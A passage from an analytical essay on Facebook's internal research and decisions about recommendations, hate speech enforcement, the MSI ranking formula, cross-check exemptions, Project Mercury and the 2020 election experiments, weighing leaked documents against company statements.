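After the attack on the Capitol, Facebook made the ban on recommending civic groups permanent and extended it to health groups. It also decided not to promote any group during the group's first 21 days. By the end of January it had dissolved 40 of the 100 groups in the August presentation. Rosen told Horwitz that the changes were not an admission that the earlier rules had been too loose. He said that several years before, "you might not have seen the same set of behaviors". That is hard to reconcile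 with Lee's presentation, which had described extremist groups, hyperactive members and growth driven by recommendations four years earlier.

### Carol Smith and the test user in India

In 2019 Facebook's researchers created accounts for three fictional users: one in India, an American conservative called Carol Smith and an American liberal called Karen Jones. All three engaged only with content that Facebook recommended, according to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*.

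The report on the conservative account was called "Carol's Journey to QAnon". QAnon is the conspiracy theory that Trump was fighting a secret ring of child abusers. Carol was looking for conservative news and humour. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* reports that she began by following a few verified or high-quality pages, including the official pages of Fox News, Donald Trump and Melania Trump. Kissane quotes the researchers' timings, which differ for pages and groups.

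| Account | Time | What Facebook recommended or showed |
|---|---|---|
| Carol Smith | 1 day | Increasingly polarising pages |
| Carol Smith | 2 days | The first conspiracy pages |
| Carol Smith | Less than 1 week | QAnon |
| Carol Smith | 1 week | Group suggestions in the feed that were entirely political or right-leaning |
| Carol Smith | Just over 1 week | Conspiracy groups |
| Karen Jones | Within days | "Moscow Mitch" memes, which mocked the Republican senator Mitch McConnell |
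| Test user in India | Within 3 weeks | A near-constant stream of nationalist content, false news and gore |

A research team created the Indian account on 4 February 2019, during a trip to the country. BusinessWorld's *In just 21 days, Facebook led new user to gore, fake news* describes the invented user as a 21-year-old woman from Hyderabad who lived in Jaipur. She followed only pages and groups that Facebook recommended or that she found through those recommendations. At first she saw little, because Facebook is fairly empty for a person without friends, though its video service offered her soft pornography.

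On 11 February the researcher began exploring recommended content, starting with harmless choices such as BBC News India and the official page of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party. Three days later an attack in Kashmir killed 40 Indian security personnel, and India later carried out air strikes in Pakistan. The feed filled with anti-Pakistan hate speech, pictures of a beheading and fake photographs of the strikes. Iyengar reported in *Partisanship, employee dissent and 'dead bodies'* that many of the groups behind this material had benign names. One group that promised "things that make you laugh" carried a false story about the deaths of 300 terrorists. The researcher wrote that they had seen more images of dead people in three weeks than in their whole life before.

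The account had followed recommendations for only three days when the attack happened, so it is hard to separate the recommendation system's effects from those of the news. According to Michigan Public's *Facebook dithered in curbing divisive user content in India* (2021), the researcher acknowledged that these weeks were not typical but thought they showed how such content "could totally take over" in a crisis. That seems right, and false reports of atrocities are most dangerous in a crisis. In a May 2019 note, which Iyengar also saw, Facebook's researchers called that spring's national election "surprisingly quiet" and credited the work of 40 teams and nearly 300 people.

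Test accounts are good at isolating the recommendation system. The Carol account had no friends with odd opinions and no history of searching for conspiracies, so the suggestions must have come from Facebook's software and the few pages the account had followed. But real users have friends whose posts fill their feeds, and they ignore most of what Facebook suggests. One account also cannot show how often this happened to other users. Outsiders had no way to measure that, but Facebook probably could have used its logs to count how many real new users who followed Fox News and Trump received a QAnon suggestion in their first week.

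An invented person has no beliefs, so these studies did not test whether recommendations change anyone's views. Facebook's public defence focused on that gap. Lena Pietsch, its director of policy communications, told CBS News that polarisation had been growing in the US for decades before Facebook existed, and that it was falling in some countries where Facebook use had risen. Her argument counts against blaming Facebook for American polarisation as a whole. It does little to address the work of the researchers who ran the Carol account, who had shown only that Facebook was suggesting conspiracy theories to a user who had not asked for them. BuzzFeed News noted that a paper on polarisation circulated inside Facebook in March 2021 similarly did not address data on divisive content that departing employees had cited.

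Facebook said it had used the studies. A spokesperson told CBS News that Carol's account had helped inform the decision to remove QAnon. In a Bloomberg article that BusinessWorld reprinted, a spokeswoman said the India work on "one hypothetical test account" had led to more rigorous analysis and to unspecified changes in the recommendation systems.

### How much hate speech Facebook removed

Several teams estimated how much of the hate speech on Facebook the company took down. In mid-2019 a senior engineer put the figure at 2% and doubted that it could rise above 10% to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy. In March 2021 another team estimated 3% to 5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carried the Journal's reporting, describes the hate speech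 figures as the percentage of all hate speech views that came from posts removed by automated systems. An excerpt in Kissane gives the same numbers but refers to hate speech "posted to Facebook", so it is unclear whether they measure views or posts. Either way, every estimate was 5% or lower. A separate study estimated that Facebook acted on 0.23% of hate speech in Afghanistan.

These excerpts come from Haugen's complaints to the SEC. Kissane warns that Haugen's lawyers would naturally have chosen passages that contradicted the company's public statements, so she relied only on points that several excerpts supported.

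The rates were low partly because Facebook was careful about deleting posts automatically. One internal document describes the usual method: pay people to label 100,000 posts as hateful or not, train software on the labels, and let it delete posts at 95% precision, meaning that 95 of every 100 deletions are correct. To be right that often, the software has to leave up every post it is unsure about, which includes most hate speech. The employee who described the method thought it was "never going to make much of a dent".

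Publicly, Facebook cited a very different number, saying in 2020 that it found about 95% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. This "proactive rate" covers only posts that the company removed. In Kissane's example, Facebook removes 5% of 2,000 hateful posts, or 100 posts, of which software finds 95 and users report 5. The proactive rate is 95%, but 1,900 hateful posts stay up. Many news outlets nevertheless reported that Facebook was catching 95% of all hate speech.

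The proactive rate can also rise when users report less. Fox Business reported that in 2019 Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. For illustration, suppose Facebook removes 80 posts found by software and 20 more because of complaints. The proactive rate is 80%. If complaints then lead to only 10 removals, the rate rises to 80 ÷ 90, or 89%, although Facebook has removed fewer posts.

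Rosen (2021) replied for the company in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. He agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and said that the company had always put more weight on prevalence. By that measure, hate speech made up 0.05% of the content people viewed and had fallen by almost half in three quarters. He also objected to judging the company by removals alone. When the software flags a post as possible hate speech, Facebook may show it to fewer people or stop recommending the group it came from. A lower threshold for deletion would also remove posts by people describing or condemning abuse they had received.

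Rosen's point about reduced distribution is a good one, because a removal rate doesn't count it. But most of what people view is harmless, so prevalence could be 0.05% even if Facebook missed nearly all hate speech. The halving of prevalence is better evidence that enforcement was improving, though results in particular languages can be much worse than the worldwide average. A 2021 internal report on India found that much anti-Muslim content was "never flagged or actioned" because Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers, the software that detects such posts. Facebook told the Associated Press that it had introduced hate speech classifiers in Hindi in 2018 and in Bengali in 2020. Perhaps the classifiers existed but missed this kind of post.

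### Exemptions for prominent users

Facebook publicly claimed that it removed content that broke its rules "no matter who posts it", but an internal programme called XCheck, or cross-check, treated politicians, celebrities and other prominent users differently. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Says Its Rules Apply to All* revealed in September 2021 that XCheck had exempted high-profile users from some or all of the rules. The programme covered millions of people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta's Cross-Check Program*.

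Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) explains that the company built XCheck to avoid removing legitimate posts by mistake. A spokesman, Andy Stone, described it as an additional step for content that "could require more understanding". But an internal report on 2020 found that Facebook reviewed less than 10% of the content XCheck covered, CBS News reported. A confidential 2019 review, quoted in Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*, had already called the favouritism widespread and "not publicly defensible".

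The company had promised to apply one set of rules to everyone, and its own reviewers found that it did not. That finding does not depend on an estimate of what users would otherwise have done. The published figures do not show how many rule-breaking posts stayed up as a result, or how many people saw them.

After the Journal's article, Facebook asked for advice on the programme from the Oversight Board, a body it funds to review its content decisions. In December 2022 the Board criticised the unequal treatment and the lack of clear criteria for who got on the lists. The path onto the lists was less clear for journalists and human rights groups than for business partners and government leaders. Posts that Facebook had already identified as breaking its rules stayed fully visible while they waited for the extra review, and Meta told the Board that a decision took more than five days on average.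 A post by a famous person can reach most of its audience in that time. Meta responded that its changes would make the system "more effective, accountable and equitable". It kept a form of the extra review, which it renamed Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024.

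## What experiments showed about ranking and time away from the apps

Logs and test accounts recorded what Facebook's software did, but Facebook needed experiments to learn what the same users would have seen or felt under a different system. It changed the ranking for a randomly chosen share of users, left it alone for everyone else, and compared the two groups. Because users were assigned at random, a large difference between the groups afterwards almost certainly came from the change. Engineers ran such tests before they launched a new ranking formula, and integrity staff used the same method to look for harm.

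### How the MSI score works

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less throughout 2017, and the company's researchers never worked out why. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. Facebook responded with a ranking change called meaningful social interactions (MSI). *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) presented it as a way to favour posts that start conversations. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to get more out of it. The company said much less in public about the fall in engagement.

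MSI is a points system with two uses. Facebook measured its own success by adding up the points for interactions that had taken place, and it ranked posts by predicting which interactions they would produce. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, describe the prediction. More than a thousand posts may be waiting when a user opens the app. A simple model cuts them to about 500, and more powerful models then make the predictions for each one. Leaving out the many other signals Facebook uses, a post's score is roughly:

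score = closeness × [(probability of a like × its weight) + (probability of a comment × its weight) + …]

Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reported the weights given in an internal note for the first half of 2018. The table applies them, with invented probabilities, to two posts a user might see: a friend's photo of a new baby and a friend's post attacking vaccination rules.

| Interaction | Weight | Baby photo | Vaccination post |
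|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40% × 1 = 0.40 | 8% × 1 = 0.08 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 5% × 5 = 0.25 | 6% × 5 = 0.30 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 | 0 | 4% × 5 = 0.20 |
| "Significant" comment | 30 | 1% × 30 = 0.30 | 6% × 30 = 1.80 |
| Total | | 0.95 | 2.38 |

The vaccination post scores two and a half times as high as the baby photo, even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo. Comments supply three quarters of the vaccination post's points, and the formula gives angry and kind comments the same 30 points. A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Messages and reshares could also earn 30 points. Metz puts an event RSVP at 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz put it at 30, the same as a significant comment.

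The closeness multiplier lowered the scores of some of these arguments. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. In the example, an argument among strangers would score 0.71, below the baby photo, but one among members of the same group would score 1.19, still above it.

Facebook chose the weights in just over a month. It asked over 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They cared more about who responded to them than about how, and many saw little value in having their posts reshared. Facebook also analysed experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore partly reflect what gets people to post, not just what they value. Jenna Burrell, research director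 at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman said that significant research had gone into MSI and that the company ran three tests before launch.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that until late 2020 a comment containing only a full stop counted for as much as 15 likes. Facebook tended to set high weights on features it wanted people to adopt, and the weight for live video went as high as 600. Scores also had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that a few reached a billion. When Facebook suspected that a post was harmful, it could halve the score. That would move an ordinary post far down the feed, but a post with a billion points would keep half a billion and could stay at the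 top. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

### What the new score rewarded

At first MSI did what the business needed. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Accounts differ on whether people spent less time there, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Hagey and Horwitz report that they did, but according to a 2019 research note that Metz saw, MSI raised the time users spent looking at their feeds during 2018. The two results may cover different periods or measures of time.

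The benefits also varied by country. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September it was using a mix of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that raising MSI no longer did much to increase the number of times people opened the app.

Researchers soon saw drawbacks too. In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while his company's articles on animals and self-care struggled. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so Peretti had an interest in getting the formula changed. But a Facebook researcher looked at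 links from BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks. The comments may not have caused the clicks, since an outrageous story could attract both.

Political parties described a similar incentive. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team believed the new algorithm had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. Nobody had run an experiment on parties, and politicians have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks. But parties in several countries told the researchers much the same thing, and it is what one would expect from a formula that gave 30 points to a comment and one to a like.

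### The angry reaction

Facebook added five emoji reactions to the "like" in 2016, and from 2017 it counted each one as five likes when ranking posts. An employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Merrill and Oremus report from internal documents that Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four likes in 2018, and that in 2019 its data scientists found angry reactions were much more frequent on false or toxic posts about politics and on false posts about health. Zuckerberg had publicly suggested using the angry face to show dislike, although angry reactions pushed posts up the feed.

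In July 2019 employees began circulating a proposal to cut the value of several reactions to one like or to zero. Facebook dropped a plan to do this worldwide at the last minute. "The voice of caution won out," a staff member wrote later, because the company preferred not to treat some emotions as worth more than others. Caution had some merit, since, as employees pointed out, anger is a basic human emotion and protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it. But Facebook had already made a judgement about anger when it counted an angry reaction as several likes.

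In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes after further research showed that users disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, even from friends. That September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and raised that of "love" to two likes. Metz found that staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", so public relations had some part in the choice.

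After the change, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence", and were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus do not say how large these improvements were. Facebook also made other changes to the formula around the same time, including ignoring one-character comments, which makes it harder to tell how much the change to the angry reaction contributed.

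The steady activity is not surprising, because in 2020 users clicked "angry" only 429 million times a week, against 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at the original weight of five, angry clicks would have produced about 2.1 billion points a week, under 2% of the total from all three reactions. Facebook could remove those points without changing most people's feeds, while the posts that relied on them lost a lot. This makes the delay of more than a year after the 2019 findings harder to defend on business grounds, though executives could not have been sure of the result before testing it.

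The change also had limits. In the invented example above, setting the angry reaction's weight to zero lowers the vaccination post's score from 2.38 to 2.08, still more than twice the baby photo's score. Comments and reshares created the larger incentive. That spring, Facebook had reduced one part of the reward for reshares, downstream MSI, for political and health posts.

### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

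The angry reaction was an easy case because fixing it didn't reduce visits to Facebook. A test in November 2020 was harder. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reported that researchers had asked users whether particular posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. The team trained software to predict which posts users would rate bad, then moved those posts down the feed.

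In early tests, demoting objectionable posts meant that users saw fewer of them, as the team had hoped, but users also opened Facebook less often. The researchers' summary said that "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". Because of that decrease, they ran a second experiment that demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. Users saw more bad posts than in the first version, but they didn't open Facebook less often or spend less time on it. Facebook approved the second version.

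Joe Osborne, the company's spokesman, said that no News Feed change "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". That may be true, since the team could have had other reasons. But in its own summary, the team gave the loss of sessions as the only problem with the stronger version, so the drop in visits clearly mattered a great deal.

The test is good evidence of a trade-off, but Roose and colleagues did not report the numbers needed to judge its size. The decision would look much worse if sessions fell by 0.1% than if they fell by 5%. The ratings were also matters of opinion. A user may call an accurate news report bad for the world because the news is bad, or because it embarrasses a politician they support. The researchers could reasonably use such ratings to improve a feed, but a demoted post was not necessarily false or harmful.

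A fall in sessions also does not show that users were worse off. People may open an app less because it has become less interesting, or because it no longer draws them into arguments they later regret. Session counts cannot separate these reasons, and the internal survey question about the world was meant to measure something they miss. Facebook had both the session and survey results, and required the stronger version to do well on both.

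In another experiment, Facebook switched off some safety measures for a subset of users to test the measures' effect. Merrill and Oremus report that these users saw more misinformation, more low-quality posts and more "sexual/shocking" content. The measures had therefore been reducing such content, which supports the company's claim that it did more than delete posts, but testing them meant giving some users a worse feed.

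### Project Mercury

The Instagram surveys had asked girls to judge how the app affected them, which meant imagining life without it. In a deactivation study, researchers avoid this problem by having some people stop using an app and comparing how they feel with how those who keep using it feel.

Facebook began a study called Project Mercury in 2019. According to Morris's *Allegations against Meta*, it was supposed to examine how the company's apps affected polarisation, news habits, well-being and daily social life. In the part done with the survey firm Nielsen, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

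Meta did not publish the result or carry out the later stages it had planned, as Firstpost also reports. Internally, the company said the "existing media narrative" about Facebook had tainted the findings. A staff researcher disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

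These details became public in November 2025 through *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by US school districts that are suing Meta and other companies. The lawyers wrote it to persuade a judge that the case should go to trial, so they chose the quotations that helped them most, and the underlying documents were not public when they filed it. The plaintiffs accuse Meta of burying causal evidence of harm and then telling Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. He also said that the brief relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

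Meta's objection about the media narrative is worth taking seriously. Participants knew whether they had stopped using Facebook, whereas a drug trial can use placebos to hide who is getting the drug. By 2020 people had been reading for years that social media was bad for them, so some participants may have reported feeling better because they expected to. A week is also too short to show whether the relief would have faded or grown with more time.

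These are reasons to doubt the size of the effect, but also reasons to run a better study. Researchers could have asked participants beforehand what they expected, checked whether only those who expected to improve did, and extended the break to a month. Meta already had further stages planned, so it was odd to cite a flawed method as the reason for ending the project. The company had been less demanding about evidence in 2017, when it set the MSI weights for its whole platform after about a month of surveys and data analysis.

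The plaintiffs' description also goes further than the quotations. The researcher's remark about a causal impact concerned social comparison, not depression, and any of the results can be called causal only if the researchers randomly assigned people to stop using Facebook. The main finding was about people who gave up Facebook, while the statement to Congress was about teenage girls, for whom Instagram mattered more. Mercury was a serious warning to Meta about its main product, but it did not measure how much Instagram harmed girls.

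### The 2020 election experiments

Outside researchers have since published experiments on some of the same questions. The largest set involved consenting Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists one of these, a deactivation experiment, as published in PNAS in May 2024. That experiment was about the election rather than mental health, but its publication shows that journals accept Project Mercury's basic design.

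Three other experiments in the set changed what people saw in their feeds.

| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw or did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, with no ranking by engagement | Much less time on the platforms and less engagement | No substantive effect |
| No reshared posts | Political news fell by more than half; content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6% | No significant effect |
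| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Less content from the user's own political side | No substantive effect |

In the chronological experiment, the researchers expected a feed without engagement-based ranking to reduce polarisation over political issues, but it did not. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* adds that people on the chronological feed were less likely to like a political post or mention a candidate, but they knew as much about politics and were as likely to sign a petition or attend a rally.

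Facebook had run a similar test itself in February 2018, when a researcher all but switched off ranking for 0.05% of users. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that engagement dropped, that people hid 50% more posts, and that posts from groups rose to the top. Facebook nevertheless made more money from these users. Three months later, in a presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", an employee called the evidence in favour of ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The employee also thought ranking had a less obvious drawback. Because the software hides posts from people they don't care about, users can add friends without any consequences, and bad content can then spread through these large, weak networks. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

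Internal and outside experiments both found that people use Facebook less without ranking. The results also weaken the case for a chronological feed, a popular remedy that Haugen has suggested. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* notes that employees never proposed one as a reasonable alternative in the leaked documents. Facebook's integrity staff mostly wanted to change what the ranking rewarded.

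The reshare experiment supports one of the main claims made by Facebook's data scientists, who had written that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that the amount of untrustworthy content fell by almost a third when the outside researchers removed reshares. Such content had made up only 2.6% of the average feed, so the cut brought it to about 1.8%. Removing reshares also left participants knowing less about the news.

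In the third experiment, researchers recruited about 23,000 people and showed some of them less content from like-minded sources. According to Michigan Public (2023), about half the posts users see come from such sources, and for one user in five the share is at least three quarters. Reducing this share did not change how participants judged the presidential candidates.

These results seriously weaken the claim that Facebook's ranking made individual Americans much more polarised, since large changes to people's feeds left their political attitudes about the same. They do less to undermine the work of the integrity researchers, who had mainly shown that the ranking spread false and hostile posts. A feed can contain a lot of misinformation without changing the reader's politics, particularly during a presidential campaign, when most people have already made up their minds and hear about the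 candidates from many other sources.

The participants were also unusually heavy users. In the chronological experiment, people who kept the ordinary ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American user, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. Heavy users may have firmer political views, or may have already absorbed so much from Facebook that changing the feed had little effect.

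Facebook's ordinary feed was also somewhat unusual at the time. Before the election, Facebook said it had stopped recommending political groups. Several days after the election, Zuckerberg approved an emergency change that gave more weight to the quality of news publishers. Roose and colleagues report that CNN, The New York Times and NPR became much more visible, and hyperpartisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less so. If Facebook had temporarily improved its ranked feed, a comparison with a chronological feed in that period would show a smaller difference than in a normal month, and ranking would look less harmful than it usually was.

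The emergency measures probably do not account for the findings on polarisation, because participants without reshares still saw far less political news than the comparison group, and their attitudes did not change. But the measures are a good reason not to treat autumn 2020 as a fair test of how much misinformation Facebook's ranking normally spread.

Experiments of this kind also miss the effect that the Polish and Spanish parties had described. When a few thousand people get a different feed, politicians and publishers keep writing for the billions who do not. If MSI pushed parties to post more attacks, people in both groups of an experiment would see those attacks, so comparing the groups would not reveal the effect. Measuring it would require changing the ranking for a whole country and seeing whether its parties posted differently. Facebook already used different versions of the ranking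 in different countries, so it could have run that test, but outside researchers would have needed its help.

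## How executives decided on the proposals

Integrity teams needed executives' approval to change Facebook, even when a test had gone well. Outsiders know about the executives' decisions from leaked memos, people who attended the meetings or heard about them, and emails that lawyers have quoted in court. Most of this evidence gives one side of a disagreement.

### The review

A significant change to the News Feed's ranking usually went through four steps:

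1. An integrity team found a problem and designed a change to reduce it, such as a lower score for a certain kind of post.
2. The team tested the change and measured its effect on harmful content and on engagement.
3. Engineering managers considered the proposal, along with representatives of public policy, legal, marketing and public relations. Employees nicknamed this review "Eat Your Veggies".
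4. If the reviewers could not agree, staff wrote up the different positions and took them to Zuckerberg.

Lindsey Shepard, a former product-marketing director who helped set up the review, told Horwitz and Seetharaman that it came from a reasonable worry that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. She thought engineers used to a lot of autonomy had "over-rotated a bit" in trying to correct Facebook's faults after the 2016 election. Kaplan said that he and other executives had approved some changes meant to improve civic discussion. When he resisted others, he said, he was trying to "instill some discipline, rigor and responsibility into the process".

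Rosen gave the company's explanation, which was a little different, in *Investments to Fight Polarization*, a reply posted the day after the Journal's May 2020 article. He wrote that Facebook had set up the review because critics said technology companies did too little to anticipate unintended uses of their products. These are all sensible reasons to have a review, because a ranking change affects billions of people and a team that has spent months on an idea is not the best judge of its side effects.

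The critics objected mainly to who took part in the decisions. Kaplan's public policy staff, whose job was to keep governments and politicians happy, also had a say in how the ranking treated politicians' posts. The fullest statement of this complaint is *Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal Facebook memo that a departing employee posted in December 2020. The employee wrote that communications and public policy staff often blocked changes that might harm powerful political actors, and proposed a "firewall" between those staff and decisions about content. News organisations in most democracies similarly separate their editors from their business side.

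Others had made the same argument that year. An engineering lead for Civic Integrity wrote in June 2020 that Facebook was asking the same people to apply its principles consistently and to plan for how governments would react. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, thought it was very hard to make decisions based on principle while also being responsible for keeping politicians from regulating or investigating the company. He added that outside the US, Facebook generally hired its local policy heads from the ruling party.

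Some colleagues disagreed in the memo's comments. One thought Facebook was already suppressing too much speech, and that it was contradictory to want executives to intervene less while the company became more opinionated. The author admitted that the argument was not "fully-coherent", but thought Facebook could have opinions about quality without favouring a party. Another colleague was torn, because offended governments might ban, tax or break up the company and so end the good it did. That risk is real, and it is a good reason for executives to hear from policy staff, but not necessarily to give them a veto. Another commenter pointed out that Twitter had the two functions report to different people.

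### Common Ground and the charge of paternalism

Common Ground's data scientists had found that some groups, often hobby groups, brought people from different backgrounds together constructively. Other groups seemed to encourage members to fight, spread falsehoods or demonise outsiders. The team wanted to recommend a wider range of groups and give moderators better ways to contain quarrels. In a 2018 document, the team promised not to build products "that attempt to change people's beliefs".

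The team expected its ideas to be unpopular. It called some of them "antigrowth" and wrote that they would require Facebook to "take a moral stance". It also wanted academics and nonprofits to lend the changes credibility because, according to a presentation that summer, "People don't trust us".

Kaplan called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic", according to people who heard him and spoke to Horwitz and Seetharaman. Zuckerberg took a similar position publicly in an October 2019 speech at Georgetown University, saying, "You can't impose tolerance top-down."

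The objection has some force, because a company that steers people towards politer arguments is deciding how they ought to talk. But it applies much less to some proposals than to others. Moderators would have decided whether to move a quarrel into a subgroup, so that tool would have given users more control over their own groups. Facebook was already using software to choose which groups to recommend, so suggesting a wider range would have changed how it made that choice.

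Cox lost most of his fights over Common Ground and integrity ranking, according to people involved, and the team later disbanded. Horwitz and Seetharaman do not report a decision on each idea, or a test of how much the ideas would have reduced engagement. The word "antigrowth" is therefore good evidence of what the staff expected executives to care about, but much weaker evidence of why the executives said no.

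### Proposals that affected conservatives more

Executives made a clearer decision on Sparing Sharing, the News Feed integrity team's plan to limit the extra influence of hyperactive users. It would have most affected content favoured by the far right and far left, and given people in the middle more influence. Uribe called this "the happy face". Data scientists also thought the plan would help against spam and coordinated manipulation of the kind Russia had attempted in 2016.

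Kaplan and other senior executives resisted. According to people familiar with the comments, Kaplan asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop whose members became super-sharers to promote their cookies. He told the Journal he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%. He also asked them not to bring him something like that again.

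Suppose the full version would have cut the reach of a post that hyperactive users favoured from 1,000 views to 500. At a fifth of the weighting, the post would have kept 900 views if the effect shrank in proportion. Facebook has not published a test of the reduced version, so outsiders cannot tell whether it still did much to reduce spam. Uribe left within the year. He said he was frustrated with executives' narrow focus on how integrity changes would affect American politics, and that proposals like his had the opposite political effect in other countries.

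Facebook had reasons to be nervous about American conservatives. In 2016 it was accused of suppressing conservative outlets in its list of trending news. An internal review did not substantiate the accusations, but they damaged the company's reputation on the right, and Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, became more involved in ranking decisions. Hagey and Horwitz report that in June 2018 the chair of the Republican National Committee and the House majority leader complained to Facebook executives about the company's algorithms.

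Several other proposals ran into the same problem:

- Negative reviews by the policy team ended work on a system for classifying hyperpolarised content. The wider review stopped a plan to suppress clickbait about politics more than other clickbait.
- In July 2020 reviewers vetoed a set of changes to group recommendations. The December memo quotes the written reason, which was that the affected producers might accuse Facebook of bias during the election.
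- "Correct the record" would have told users that they had interacted with false news and pointed them to a fact-check. Facebook already did this for people who had shared false claims about Covid-19. Two people told Roose and colleagues that policy executives vetoed an extension to other subjects because the notices would go disproportionately to people who shared false news from right-wing sites.
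- A classifier for "hate bait" found posts that broke no rule but drew a flood of hateful comments. Facebook used it on groups but not on pages. Two people said this was because on pages it would mainly have affected right-wing publishers.

Rosen disputed the accounts of "correct the record" and "hate bait". He said the notices had not worked as well as Facebook hoped. He also said that demoting pages for hate bait could punish publishers for their followers' comments and would let opponents hurt a page by filling it with abuse. He denied that politics or a loss of usage had decided either case. His point about abuse is a good one, and groups are less exposed to that tactic because their administrators can control who joins. But a technical flaw in a proposal doesn't rule out political opposition to it, so the sources could also be right that policy staff cared about the political effect.

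The July 2020 veto is therefore the best evidence that fear of seeming biased could stop a proposal, because there is a written record of the reason. The memo's author also found that in early 2020 policy staff had challenged several decisions to label publishers as repeat sharers of misinformation. Most of these publishers were large and conservative, including Breitbart and PragerU. One request included a warning that a publisher was "extremely sensitive" and had not hesitated to go public about alleged bias.

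Refusing a proposal because it affects one political side more can favour that side. If that side shares more clickbait, for example, any measure against clickbait will affect it more. But an unequal effect can also be a sign that a classifier is wrongly labelling a political style as low quality. Executives could have distinguished these cases by asking for the classifier's error rate on each side.

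### Downstream MSI

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. The data scientist argued that harmful posts could go viral this way before Facebook caught them. Colleagues later focused on downstream MSI, the part of the ranking score that predicts how much engagement a post will get after it is reshared.

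Hagey and Horwitz report that early tests on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020 and was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other content. In an April 2020 memo about the briefing, she told colleagues, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

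This is the clearest written evidence that concern for growth could determine whether a proposal went ahead, although it is Stepanov's summary and not Zuckerberg's own words. Zuckerberg had allowed the change for politics and health, where false information probably does the most damage, and he did not rule out extending it. But the condition he set was about MSI, and the ranking team had concluded a year earlier that raising MSI no longer did much to bring people back to the app, so it is not clear that a fall in MSI would have hurt the business much.

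Some integrity staff had doubts about the method too. The employee who wrote the memo on political influence also posted a critique of "de-amplification", an idea close to Stepanov's. The critique used a simplified formula for a post's value in the ranking:

V = γ₁ × (upstream + γ₂ × downstream)

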